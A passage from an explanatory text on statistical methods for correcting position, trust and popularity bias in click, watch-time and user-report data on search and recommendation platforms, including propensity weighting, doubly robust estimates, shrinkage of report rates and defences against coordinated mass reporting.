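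*Expectation-maximisation* needs no swaps. It alternates between guessing what people saw and updating the estimates in light of that guess. Take item B and start with a 0.25 chance of being seen and a 0.20 chance of a click once seen. Of the 950 people who did not click, the proportion who had seen B is

0.25 × (1 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.25 × 0.20) ≈ 0.21

That makes about 200 people. Adding the 50 who clicked gives 250 people who saw B, so the updated estimates are 250/1,000 = 0.25 and 50/250 = 0.20. These match the starting values, so the procedure has converged. With worse starting values and many items at many positions, it repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

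A person rarely sees the same item more than once, so platforms replace the click chance for each item with a model that predicts it from features. If that model is wrong, the visibility estimates will be wrong too. In the Google Drive test, estimates from this kind of expectation-maximisation were far from the swap results. Expectation-maximisation can, however, estimate the trust model. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues used it because swaps cannot separate lower visibility from lower trust.

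### When position and quality always move together

A deeper problem is that the procedure's answer for item B depends on its starting values. Suppose it begins with a 0.50 chance of being seen and a 0.10 chance of a click once seen. It then calculates that 450 of the 950 people who did not click had seen the item. Adding the 50 who clicked gives 500 who saw it, so the updated estimates are again 0.50 and 0.10. This answer and the earlier one both fit B's clicks perfectly. If B and every other item shown at position 3 appear only there, more data will not help choose between them.

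Raw click rates overstate how much visibility falls with position. A good ranker puts better items first, so the average click rate falls partly because quality falls. Suppose items at position 1 are twice as appealing as those at position 3 and four times as likely to be seen. The raw click rate at position 3 is then one eighth of the rate at position 1, and a platform that used 0.125 as the chance of being seen would correct B's click rate to 0.40, double its true value. In the Google Drive test, raw click rates were the least accurate of the methods.

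The same difficulty affects the models that many companies now use. A *two-tower model* has one neural network that scores an item's features and another that scores its position and other circumstances, such as the device. The model adds the two scores and converts the sum to a click probability. After training, it ranks items using only the first score. But if an item never changes position, adding 1 to the score of its position and subtracting 1 from its own score leaves the predicted click probability unchanged.

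Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, found that preventing this requires items to move between positions in a way that links all the positions together. If items swap between positions 1 and 2, and between 3 and 4, but never between the two pairs, the platform cannot compare the pairs. Similar items at different positions can substitute for moves, provided the model gives similar items similar scores. Such substitutes are harder to find as engineers add features, because fewer items are then alike.

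Their paper also helps explain a puzzling earlier result, that two-tower models do worse when they learn from the clicks of a better ranker. In simulations based on Bing search data, a good ranker did no harm as long as the model could represent the users' true behaviour. But when the ranker used 136 features and the model had only 100 of them, the visibility estimates were wrong, and they got worse as the ranking became less random. Giving more weight to rare placements reduced the added error, except when the ranking had no randomness.

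Measures against harm could cause this kind of error. Suppose a platform moves suspected misinformation down its feed using a score that the click model does not have. If those posts attract more clicks than their other features suggest, the model will attribute the extra clicks to position and overestimate how many people look that far down. It will then correct too little for the low position of every harmless post shown there. The platform can fix this by giving the click model the score or by randomly varying the positions of some harmless posts.

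### Endless feeds and autoplay video

Click models describe how people choose among several items, so they have to change with the layout. Some streaming services arrange films in rows that users swipe sideways. *Riding the Carousel* (2025), an eye-tracking study of such an interface, found that after swiping a row, people started from the item they had just been looking at and read from right to left. A model based on left-to-right reading would give wrong estimates of what they had seen. Click models therefore need a separate estimate of the chance that an item is seen for each row, column and type of screen.

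A full-screen video feed gives users almost no choice among items. On the large Chinese platform in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a video starts as soon as the user opens the app and replays until the user scrolls on. Exposure is nearly forced, so S is close to 1 for whatever is on the screen. Users don't choose which video starts, so the informative action is the skip. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) calls click-through rate a misleading proxy for satisfaction in these feeds.

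A platform still has to define exposure. In the logs behind *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), 21% of the recorded encounters between a user and a video had no watch time, while some had a watch time longer than the video. A platform could count a video as seen only after it has been on screen for a second, and it could record replays separately so that a video repeating on an unattended phone isn't mistaken for strong interest.

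A model of skipping can follow the viewer through a video in the way the cascade model follows a reader down a page. Divide the video into segments, and let dₜ be the chance that someone who reaches segment t leaves during it. Then

P(still watching after segment t) = (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₜ)

Suppose 1,000 people start a video. In the first two seconds 400 leave, in the next ten seconds 60 of the remaining 600 leave, and in the ten after that 270 of the remaining 540 leave, so the skip rates are 40%, 10% and 50%. The people who left early rejected the video at first sight, while the late jump suggests that something in the third segment drove people away. If the video makes a false medical claim just after that segment, at most 270 people heard it. Five reports of the claim are then 1.9% of the people who could have objected, rather than 0.5% of everyone who started the video.

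*Generate the browsing process for short-video recommendation* (Feng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes a model that predicts watch time on the video app Kuaishou from a sequence of segments. *Short Video Segment-level User Dynamic Interests Modeling in Personalized Recommendation* (2025) describes one that predicts the segment in which a user will skip. *Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network* (2025) describes a model, tested at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, that uses a separate exponential curve to represent quick skips. The paper reports that removing this curve made the model more than 6% worse at recognising skips within two, four or six seconds.

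Position still matters in a swipe feed because only people who keep swiping reach the fiftieth video. The skip rate there comes from unusually persistent or bored users, so a platform that compares it with the skip rate of the fifth video is comparing different groups of people.

A skip is also ambiguous. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, point out that a short view can mean dislike, quick satisfaction or a search for something else. To help interpret it, *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) compares each viewing time with those of other people who watched the same video, and with the user's own viewing times on other videos. Five seconds is a sign of interest from someone who usually skips after two, but a rejection from someone who usually watches to the end. The comparison with other viewers can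 miss a video that upsets nearly everyone who sees it, because leaving early is normal for that video.

Chang and colleagues at Google built a similar comparison into a model for YouTube Shorts. One part predicts each reaction from only the video's length, the user's habits and the circumstances of the session. A second part learns what this baseline leaves unexplained and represents it with separate numbers for how much people watch, how readily they respond and whether the response is positive or negative. The ranking score leaves out how readily people respond, because they may be liking the video or complaining about it. In live tests the model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%, which is good evidence that it predicts enjoyment better than the previous system.

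*Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) used automated viewers that either skipped every video after three seconds or watched videos on a chosen topic, such as the war in Ukraine, for longer. Differences in watch time of 3 to 60 seconds produced large and lasting shifts in the recommendations, although trending videos and the time of day may have contributed. Someone who takes ten seconds to realise that a video is distressing before skipping it may therefore be shown more like it, unless the platform can distinguish that delay from interest.

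## Reweighting reactions by the chance of being seen

*Inverse-propensity weighting* counts each recorded reaction 1/p times, where p is the chance that the user saw the item. If one in five users sees a slot, a report from that slot counts as five, to account for users who would have reported the post but never saw it. Statisticians have used the same idea since the 1950s to correct surveys that were less likely to reach some people than others. Platforms usually estimate p with a click model.

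### Why the weights give the right average

Take a post at a position where the chance of being seen is p. The record C is 1 only if the user saw the post (S = 1) and would react on seeing it (R = 1). Over many such showings,

average of C/p = P(S = 1 and R = 1) / p

= P(S = 1) × P(R = 1) / p

= P(R = 1)

The second line assumes that, at a given position, whether people see the post is independent of how they would react to it. The third assumes that p is the true chance of being seen, and dividing by p requires it to be above zero.

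Suppose a post appears 10,000 times in a slot that everyone sees and gets 20 reports. It appears another 10,000 times in a slot that one person in five sees and gets 4 reports. The raw report rate is 24/20,000 = 0.12%. Dividing each slot's reports by the chance of being seen gives (20 + 4/0.2)/20,000 = 0.20%, the share of people who would report the post if they all saw it.

The reweighted figure is still a rate of reporting, and only human judgement can show whether the post is harmful. The weights also apply to signs of approval, such as likes, which can work against a safety measure. If a platform moves suspected misinformation to a slot that 2% of people see, each like there counts 50 times, and a ranker trained on weighted likes may learn to move similar posts back up.

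### When the conditions fail

If the platform uses the wrong p, the average comes out as P(R = 1) multiplied by the true chance and divided by the one it used. In the lower slot, using 0.25 instead of 0.2 turns a report rate of 0.20% into 0.16%, while using 0.1 turns it into 0.40%. Guessing too high is safer, because the result then falls between the raw rate and the true one. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) likewise found that, for rankers trained on simulated clicks, overestimating small chances still worked better than ignoring position, but underestimating them could hurt performance.

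A post that the ranker never shows (p = 0) gets no reports, whatever it contains, so there is nothing to weight. Oosterhuis (2022) points out in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* that a ranker trained on weighted clicks treats such items as completely irrelevant and pushes them to the bottom, where they stay unseen.

The independence condition is the easiest to overlook. When it fails, the average is the reaction rate among people who saw the post, which may differ from the rate among everyone else. Suppose a quarter of users are heavy scrollers who see the lower slot half the time, and the rest see it one time in ten. Overall, one in five see it, as before. If 0.05% of the heavy scrollers and 0.25% of the others would report the post, the true rate is 0.20%. But 10,000 showings produce only 2.5 reports on average, and weighting them by five gives 0.125%,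 which is too low because the users most likely to report the post rarely scroll down to it.

Using a separate p for each group, 0.5 and 0.1, restores the 0.20%. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) deals with this problem in search, where weights based on an average user are wrong if users differ both in what they want and in how far down the results they look.

Independence also fails when the position itself changes the reaction, as in the trust bias that Agarwal, Wang and colleagues measured. As before, vₖ is the chance of being seen at position k, and hₖ and mₖ are the click rates for relevant and irrelevant items once seen. The corrected weight first subtracts the expected mistaken clicks:

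average of (C − vₖmₖ) / (vₖ × (hₖ − mₖ))

Dividing an item's reaction rate by its chance of being seen gives the chance that the item is relevant. Mistaken reactions are less serious if they are equally likely at every position. Joachims and colleagues show that they raise every item's score without changing the order, so training still finds the best ranker if it has enough data. But the scores are still too high, so a platform that used corrected reports to estimate the prevalence of harm would still be counting every mistaken report.

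*A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) criticises most existing methods for combining all these effects into a single propensity, which makes it hard to correct for position and trust together.

### How one report can move the result

Even when all three conditions hold, weighting makes estimates noisier. In the example, one more report in the top slot raises the corrected rate from 0.20% to 0.205%, while one more in the lower slot raises it from 0.20% to 0.225%, a change five times as large.

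Because C is either 0 or 1, the variance has a simple form:

variance of C/p = P(R = 1)/p − P(R = 1)²

For rare reactions the second term is tiny, so the variance is roughly proportional to 1/p. A showing in the lower slot therefore has about five times the variance of one in the top slot. Adding the lower slot raises the standard error of the weighted estimate from 0.045 percentage points, with the 10,000 top showings alone, to about 0.055 with all 20,000 showings.

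In this simple case, the platform could divide all 24 reports by the 12,000 people who saw the post. That also gives 0.20%, with less noise, but it assumes the report rate is the same in both slots. Weighting is more useful when a platform trains on many posts and people, and the posts and people in the lower slots differ from those at the top.

Real reports are usually much rarer than in the example. If 0.005% of viewers would report a post, 10,000 showings in the lower slot produce 0.1 reports on average. About nine times in ten, there will be no reports and the estimate will be zero. A single report gives an estimate of 0.05%, ten times the true rate. *Position bias in features* found a similar weakness in corrected click rates for individual documents, which it used to rank search results. The rates led to nearly ideal rankings in good conditions, but their variance grew as position bias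 got stronger.

### Clipping, self-normalised weights and doubly robust estimates

*Clipping* puts a floor, τ, under the chance of being seen:

average of C / max(p, τ)

No reaction can then count more than 1/τ times, but the estimate is too low wherever p is below τ. With τ = 0.4, each report in the lower slot counts 2.5 times instead of 5, and the slot's expected rate falls from 0.20% to 0.10%. Setting τ to 1 removes the correction.

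*Self-normalised* weighting divides by the total weight of the people who saw the item, instead of by the number of showings:

sum of C/p, divided by sum of S/p

The self-normalised estimate corrects for chance variation in how many people see a post. Suppose a post appears 100 times in the lower slot, where about 20 people should see it, but 25 do, and 5 of them hide it. Plain weighting gives a hide rate of (5/0.2)/100 = 25%. The self-normalised estimate divides by 25/0.2 = 125 instead of 100, which gives 25/125 = 20%, the rate among those who saw the post. Unlike plain weighting, it can never exceed 100%. It is slightly biased in small samples because it divides one random quantity by another, but the bias shrinks as data accumulate.

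The method needs a record of S, and it helps much more with common reactions than with rare ones. It cuts the variance in the lower slot by 44% if half of viewers would react, but by only 0.2% if one in 500 would, because nearly all the noise then comes from the handful of reports.

A *doubly robust* estimator starts from a model's predicted reaction rate, r̂, and uses the weights only to correct the model's mistakes:

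average of r̂ + (C − S × r̂)/p

Its expected error is a product:

(true p / p used − 1) × (P(R = 1) − r̂)

If either factor is zero, the error is zero, so the estimate is right on average when either the chance of being seen or the prediction is right. Suppose the true report rate is 0.20% but the model predicts 0.18%, and the platform puts the chance of being seen in the lower slot at 0.25 when it is 0.2. Plain weighting gives 0.16%. The doubly robust estimate is 0.196%, and its error is a tenth as large.

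The doubly robust estimate is biased when both the estimated chance of being seen and the predicted reaction rate are wrong. Its error is then larger than that of plain weighting if the prediction is negative or more than twice the true rate. Most models will stay within those limits for clicks, but the limits are much harder to meet for reports. A model that predicts a report rate of 0.02% when the true rate is 0.005% is already outside them.

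The table applies each method to the original 24 reports, assuming that exactly 2,000 people saw the lower slot.

| Method | Estimated report rate | Change from one more report in the lower slot |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.12% | +0.005 points |
| Plain weights | 0.20% | +0.025 points |
| Clipped, τ = 0.4 | 0.15% | +0.0125 points |
| Self-normalised | 0.20% | +0.025 points |
| Doubly robust and clipped, r̂ = 0.18% | 0.195% | +0.0125 points |

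The last row shows why platforms might combine clipping with a prediction. Clipping halves the effect of the extra report, and the prediction replaces most of what clipping removes.

Click logs rarely record S, so this method long went unused in search ranking. Oosterhuis solved this by replacing S with the chance of being seen at the position where the item appeared, and p with the average of that chance over all the positions the ranker might give the item. This version is right on average if, for each item, either the prediction or the estimate of how often the ranker uses each position is right, but it no longer protects against a wrong estimate of visibility. In the example above, replacing S with 0.25 makes the prediction cancel out, and the result is 0.16% again. The prediction also cancels out if an item always appears at the same position, unless clipping applies.

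### Training rankers on weighted clicks

*Unbiased learning to rank* means training a ranker on clicks with an objective that matches, on average, the one it would have if every result's relevance were known. The early work came from email search, where companies can't hire raters to judge results because only the mailbox's owner knows which message they wanted.

In *Learning to Rank with Selection Bias in Personal Search*, Wang, Bendersky and colleagues (2016) addressed the problem that some searches are more likely than others to enter the training data. Bendersky, Wang and colleagues (2018) illustrated this in *Learning with Sparse and Biased Feedback for Personal Search* with two kinds of search. In the first, the right email is at the top and people click it every time. In the second, it is one place lower and they click it half the time. A log of only the searches that led to a click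 therefore contains twice as many of the first kind, relative to the second, as it should. Giving the second kind double weight corrects this.

On Google's email search, weighting improved the ranking score by about 2% over the same training without weights. The score gives a search 1 if the clicked email came first, 1/2 if it came second and so on, then takes a self-normalised average using visibility weights. Because it uses these weights, the score is not an independent check on them. Wang and colleagues also found significant improvements in online experiments on a large personal search engine, which are better evidence.

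Joachims and colleagues extended the idea from whole searches to individual clicks. Their method minimizes the total rank of relevant results, which moves those results toward the top. Each click adds to this total the clicked result's new rank divided by its chance of being seen in the old ranking. A click on a result that one person in ten saw therefore counts ten times as much as a click on one that everyone saw. Results without clicks add nothing, so there is no need to determine whether people rejected them or missed them.

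They first tested it on simulated clicks, using a Yahoo search dataset in which people had judged the results. They trained a ranker on 1% of the judgements and simulated users whose chance of seeing a result was one divided by its rank. About a third of the clicks were on irrelevant results. With enough clicks, the weighted ranker approached the quality of one trained on all the human judgements. The unweighted ranker barely improved with more clicks, because they repeated the same bias. But with few clicks, the unweighted ranker was better, and clipping helped the weighted one.

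The researchers then ran a live test on a search engine for scientific articles. They trained on 21 days of real clicks and estimated the chance of being seen from a week of randomly swapped results. The smallest chance was about 0.12, so no click had a weight above about eight. For each search, they mixed results from two rankers on one page and recorded which ranker's results got more clicks. The weighted ranker won 87 searches and lost 48 against the site's hand-tuned ranker, and won 95 and lost 60 against the same method without weights. Both differences were statistically significant, though the test was small and about 40% of searches ended in a tie.

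Qin, Chen and colleagues (2020) later ran much larger live tests at Google Drive, described in *Attribute-based Propensity for Unbiased Learning in Recommender Systems*. They added weights to three systems, which suggest searches, shared files and files to open next, and changed nothing else in the models. Each A/B test covered millions of users for about two weeks.

| System | Change in click-through rate |
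|---|---|
| Suggested searches | +2.83% |
| Shared files | +1.92% |
| Next file, web | +0.94% |
| Next file, mobile | +1.42% |

The system that recommended the next file to open also learned from files that people opened without using the recommendations. Qin and colleagues assigned these files to one extra position with its own chance of being seen, so a file that someone had to search for received a higher weight.

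Their results also show that uncorrected logs can lead a team to reject a model that would get more clicks. Before the live test, the new model for shared files scored 1.24% worse than the old one on logged clicks. With the weights applied, it scored 1.19% better, and in the live test people clicked more. In the other two systems, weighted scores also matched the live results better than unweighted scores did.

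Oosterhuis tested doubly robust training only on simulated clicks. The simulation used three public search datasets with human judgements, showed only five results at a time, and included trust bias at levels based on earlier measurements. The scores below are the expected number of results per search that users both want and click.

| | Yahoo | MSLR | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranker | 1.483 | 1.110 | 1.691 |
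| Plain weights, 1 billion searches | 1.590 | 1.237 | 1.950 |
| Doubly robust, 1 million searches | 1.602 | 1.263 | 1.952 |
| Trained on human judgements | 1.628 | 1.282 | 1.994 |

In all three datasets, the doubly robust ranker did better with a million searches than the weighted one did with a billion. Even a ranker trained only on the predictions beat plain weighting at a million searches. When users could see the whole list, the advantage was smaller, and plain weighting caught up after about 10 million searches.

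Doubly robust training was also much less sensitive to heavy clipping, but it sometimes did badly with 10,000 searches or fewer. All the methods got much worse when they assumed position made no difference within the top five. The simulated users followed the same click model that the estimator assumes, so the saving may be less than thousandfold with real people.

### Production results from 2026

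Netflix uses self-normalised weights to estimate how much each row of titles on its home page contributes, meaning how much engagement would fall if the system removed the row and showed its next choice instead (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Raw Engagement*). The propensity is the chance that the system selected a row, not the chance that a viewer looked at it. Netflix doesn't have to infer these probabilities from clicks, because the system makes some selections at random and logs their probabilities.

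The engineers clipped the probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999 and required at least 100 observations per row. They then compared the estimates with the results of 11 A/B tests that had removed rows. The estimates explained 82% of the variation in the measured effects, which strongly supports using them to choose between rows without running a new experiment each time. The result is weaker evidence about correcting for visibility, because people may not scroll far enough to see a row the system has selected.

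Other recent methods avoid weights. *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026) describes a two-stage correction borrowed from econometrics. It beat existing methods on benchmark and industrial datasets, though not in a live test. In *Isotonic Layer* (2026), Cheng, Tao and colleagues at LinkedIn object to weighting because of its variance and because engineers have to re-estimate the propensities whenever the data shift. Repeated re-estimation is awkward for a feed whose model updates continuously.

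During training, their model makes two predictions for each reaction. The first doesn't use position. The second converts a relevance score into a predicted reaction for the post's actual position and device, using a curve that never falls as relevance rises. This second prediction accounts for the effect of position, and the engineers remove it before the model ranks live feeds. In an A/B test, weekly active subscribers rose by 0.63%, and professional interactions and job sessions each rose by 0.14%. A simpler method, which gave the model the position but hid it at random during training, had no significant effect. Qin and colleagues had also found no gain from a similar method at Google Drive.

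As at Google Drive, the corrected model fitted the logged reactions slightly worse. Cheng and colleagues call this a sign of success, because the logs include the effect of position and the model is meant to exclude it. This is plausible, but a model that had become worse would also fit the logs worse, so the live test is better evidence. The method also has the problem that Hager and colleagues identified. If position and quality always move together, it is impossible to tell from the logs which of them caused a click.

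The live results from Google, LinkedIn and Netflix all measure use of the product, so they can't show whether weighting makes reports a better guide to harm. One finding from LinkedIn suggests that reports would need their own correction. Clicks there were higher than expected at the top of the feed, while skips were lower. If position affected only whether people saw a post, both would fall further down the feed. A platform that weighted reports using visibility estimates from clicks could therefore correct them by the wrong amount, or even in the wrong direction.

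## Correcting for popular and rarely shown items

Position bias affects posts already on the page, but the ranker first has to select them. A ranker trained on clicks tends to select posts that people have clicked before. Those posts then get more views and clicks, which the ranker also learns from, and this results in *popularity bias*.

Suppose 10% of viewers would like each of two videos. By luck, the first gets 12 likes from its first 100 views and the second gets 8. If the platform divides the next 1,000 views in proportion to likes, the first video gains about 60 likes and the second about 40, so the gap grows from 4 likes to 24. If the platform gives all 1,000 views to the leader, the gap grows to about 104. The second video's measured like rate then stays at 8%, based on only 100 views, for as long as the platform stops showing it.

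People also copy each other. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, let 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest were divided at random among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

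Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and a song's success varied more from one world to another than chance would explain. Both effects appeared even though each person saw the songs in a random arrangement, so position can't have caused them. The effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads, much as a feed would. Quality still mattered somewhat, since independent listeners' most downloaded songs rarely did badly and their least downloaded songs rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

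### Ratings and clicks that are missing for a reason

Data are *missing not at random* when the chance of recording a reaction depends on what the reaction would have been. People mostly watch and rate films they expect to like, so a model that predicts five stars for everything can look accurate. Weighting by visibility doesn't solve this, because it assumes that whether a user sees an item doesn't depend on how they would react to it.

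Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, solved it by giving each rating a weight that depends on its value. They needed a small sample of ratings for randomly chosen items. Suppose the sample shows that users would give one star to 50% of songs and five stars to 10%, but among the ratings they volunteer, 20% are one star and 40% are five. If users rate 1% of all songs, then

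chance of rating a one-star song = 0.20 × 0.01 / 0.50 = 0.4%

chance of rating a five-star song = 0.40 × 0.01 / 0.10 = 4%

Each one-star rating should therefore count ten times as much as a five-star one. The method assumes that every rating had some chance of appearing in the log, and that this chance depends only on the number of stars. A second version needs no random sample, but assumes that recorded facts about users and items explain who rates what.

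The researchers tested the first version on Yahoo's music service, where 5,400 users had each rated ten randomly chosen songs. Weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. They calculated the weights from only 5% of those random ratings. This is encouraging for work on harm, where a platform may be able to afford only a small random sample of human judgements.

Clicks are harder to correct than ratings because a missing click doesn't always mean dislike. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, 2019) treats a click as exposure multiplied by relevance, as in the position-based model. If p is the chance that the user saw the item, each click counts as 1/p examples of a relevant item and 1 − 1/p examples of an irrelevant one.

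The second number is negative to correct for users who would have clicked the item but never saw it. Suppose four users would all click an item, but each has only a one in four chance of seeing it. On average, one clicks, and the log wrongly records the other three as uninterested. The click counts as 4 relevant examples and −3 irrelevant ones. The −3 cancels the three mistakes, leaving four relevant examples, one for each interested user.

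The method still needs a value for p. Saito and colleagues estimated it from popularity, by dividing an item's clicks by those of the most popular item and taking the square root. If the top song has 10,000 clicks and another has 100, the second has an estimated exposure of √0.01 = 0.1, so each of its clicks counts ten times and its weighted total is 1,000. Without the square root, each click would count 100 times and both songs would total 10,000, so the correction would erase every difference in popularity, including any due to quality. The researchers chose the square root themselves, and no one can tell from the clicks alone whether it is right.

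On the Yahoo data, this method improved the ranking of the top five songs by 20.4% over an earlier method that also modelled exposure. Among rarely clicked songs, it improved the top five by 11.8% over the best alternative but was worse at picking the single best song. Saito and colleagues suspect this is because the method uses the same exposure estimate for every user. In a later test on randomly shown videos, reported in *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025), this method and ordinary inverse-propensity weighting also beat uncorrected models.

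All these corrections can fail if something the platform hasn't recorded affects both what people see and how they react. *PUID* (2026) gives users' intentions and financial status as examples. One response is to assume a limit on how wrong the propensities could be and train for the worst case within it. Collecting data from randomly shown items would solve the problem properly, but *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) calls such data very expensive.

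### Interest, conformity and quality

Even after a perfect correction for exposure, some clicks reflect conformity, meaning that people click an item because others have. *Disentangling User Interest and Conformity for Recommendation with Causal Embedding* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2020) separates conformity from interest by comparing choices. If someone picks an obscure film over a famous one, fame can't explain the choice, so it probably reflects interest. The opposite choice could reflect interest or conformity. The model gives each user and film one set of numbers for interest and another for conformity, and it trains the interest numbers only on cases where the user chose the less popular film.

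On Netflix ratings, the researchers' correction raised the share of a user's favourite films that appeared in the top 20 from 11.2% to 12.6%. Weighting films by the inverse of their popularity reduced it to 10.6%, worse than no correction. The researchers chose test ratings that gave popular films no advantage, which favours any method that discounts popularity. Their model has no term for exposure, so it treats a famous film as one the user passed over, when the user may never have come across it.

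Popularity partly reflects quality, so a platform that removes all of its influence loses useful information. *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil* (2021) found that more popular items had higher average ratings in a large portion of the datasets it examined. It proposes separating quality from conformity by assuming that quality is stable while conformity follows recent clicks. This assumption is reasonable for films but risky for news, where an accurate report of an earthquake may get a sudden burst of clicks.

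How much popularity to keep also depends on why people follow it. In the model from *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023), a ranker that ignores popularity's influence on people's choices does significant harm when people use popularity only as a clue to quality. It can do reasonably well when people value popularity itself, as they might with a programme their friends are all watching. Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, simulated a market and found that choosing popular items helped the best ones rise when exploring took a moderate amount of effort. When exploring took more or less effort than that, choosing popular items was more likely to hold the best ones back.

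### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Popularity bias may drive away users with niche tastes, whose clicks could correct it. *Stay or Stray* (2026) examined about 410 million logged interactions from a commercial music service and found that nearly half of users with mainly niche tastes left, compared with a quarter of those with mainly popular tastes. The difference could have other causes, such as a small catalogue of niche music. Either way, the remaining clicks come increasingly from people who like what is already popular.

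Platforms can shift a good deal of attention to rarely shown items while taking little from popular ones. In a live test described in *Rethinking ANN-based Retrieval* (2026), a new way of collecting candidates raised views by 279% for videos that had fewer than 5,000 views. Views of the most popular group fell by only 2%, because that group already had far more views. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes how YouTube corrected for a related bias, towards creators and genres a user already watches. Creators gained exposure, while total watch time stayed level or rose slightly.

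Ordinary personalisation can help too. In a test on a news site, *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) found that personalised recommendations reduced the share of popular items by a little over 4% in relative terms.

These tests measured attention and engagement. Promoting many little-seen videos makes harm harder to detect, so a platform that does this needs a way to judge videos on very few reports.

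### Report rates for videos with few views

Suppose video A has 500 reports from 1,000,000 views and video B has 10 from 2,000. B's report rate is 0.5%, ten times A's 0.05%, even though raw counts would rank A far higher. Saito and colleagues had to estimate exposure from popularity, but a platform that logs views doesn't need to, and it shouldn't do so for reports, because it would mistake a heavily reported video for a widely seen one.

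Videos with few views can have extreme report rates by chance. If a million videos all had 2,000 views and a true report rate of 0.05%, they would average one report each, but about 3,700 of them would get five or more. A list of the videos with the highest report rates would consist largely of ones that got there by chance.

The usual remedy is *shrinkage*, which pulls each rate towards a typical one, more strongly when there are few views. The platform adds imaginary data, called a *prior*, to every video:

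estimated rate = (reports + prior reports) / (views + prior views)

With a prior of 5 reports in 10,000 views, B's estimate falls from 0.5% to 15/12,000, or 0.125%, while A's stays at 505/1,010,000, or 0.05%. B's estimate is still higher, but by a factor of 2.5 instead of ten. A video with one view and one report gets 0.06% instead of 100%, and a video nobody has seen gets the typical 0.05% instead of zero.

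The prior involves two choices. Its rate, here 0.05%, should be the average for comparable videos. Its size should depend on how much true report rates differ between videos. If nearly all videos have similar rates, an unusual rate is probably luck, and the prior should be large. For rare reactions, a good approximation is

prior reports = (average rate / standard deviation of true rates)²

A standard deviation of 0.022 percentage points gives (0.05/0.022)², or about 5 reports, which corresponds to 10,000 views at the average rate. The table applies other values to the same two videos.

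| Standard deviation of true rates | Prior | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | None | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 0.05 points | 1 report in 2,000 views | 0.05% | 0.275% |
| 0.022 points | 5 reports in 10,000 views | 0.05% | 0.125% |
| 0.011 points | 20 reports in 40,000 views | 0.05% | 0.071% |

A platform can estimate the standard deviation of true rates from past videos, after subtracting the variation expected from chance. It should include videos it removed, because leaving out the worst ones makes true rates look more alike than they are and makes the prior too strong.

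The average also has to be updated as uploads change. *After One-Click Video* (2026) considers a platform flooded with new videos because production has become cheap. If the total number of trial views stays fixed, each video gets fewer views and chance has more influence on which ones pass the trial. In the paper's example, when good videos fall from 5% of uploads to 0.05%, their share of the videos that pass falls from about 30% to less than 0.5%. A prior based on last year's uploads could misestimate harm by just as much.

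Separate priors for different languages or topics make the estimates more accurate, but they can also reflect viewers' prejudice. If hostile viewers often report videos by a religious minority, a prior for that group gives every new video by its members a high estimate before anyone has watched it.

Rates are best for finding posts that are unusually likely to be harmful, but the number of people affected also matters. To decide what to review first, a platform can multiply each post's estimated report rate by the number of views it expects the post to get next. If B is about to get 100,000 views and A 20,000, the expected number of reports is 125 for B and 10 for A.

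### Coordinated reports and likes

None of these methods helps when people agree in advance how to react to a post. They did see the post and report it, so there is no missing exposure to correct. Weighting can make the problem worse by counting false reports from rarely seen slots more heavily.

Meta defines *mass reporting* as coordinated abuse of its reporting systems to get accounts or content wrongly taken down. In 2021 it removed a network in Vietnam that had falsely reported activists and other government critics. Gleicher (2021) writes in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* that the network filed hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against its targets, mostly from authentic and duplicate accounts. Deleting fake accounts would therefore not have been enough. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) cites a case on Weibo, the Chinese social network, in which fans of celebrities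 publicly organised reports against critical posts.

Small accounts are the easiest targets because videos with fewer views need fewer reports to trigger action. If a platform acts on any video with an estimated report rate of at least 0.2%, a video with 2,000 views needs 19 reports under the prior above, while one with a million views needs 2,015. Without the prior, 4 reports would be enough for the video with 2,000 views.

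User reports are still useful. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that human inspectors upheld most reports on Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer site, even though users faced no penalty for false ones. A platform can give more weight to people whose past reports reviewers have upheld. The same shrinkage applies to these track records, since one correct report out of one doesn't show that someone is reliable. Patient attackers can still build a good record by reporting obvious spam.

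The platform can also count reports from closely linked accounts as one. If eight of B's ten reports came from members of the same group chat, B would have three reports, and its estimate would fall from 0.125% to 0.067%. Some users surveyed for *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) wanted platforms to verify that each report comes from a human and isn't politically motivated. A platform can often detect automated reports, but it can rarely identify the motive behind a single report. Using reports to trigger human review is safer than using them to trigger automatic removal, because a campaign of false reports then wastes reviewers' time without silencing anyone.

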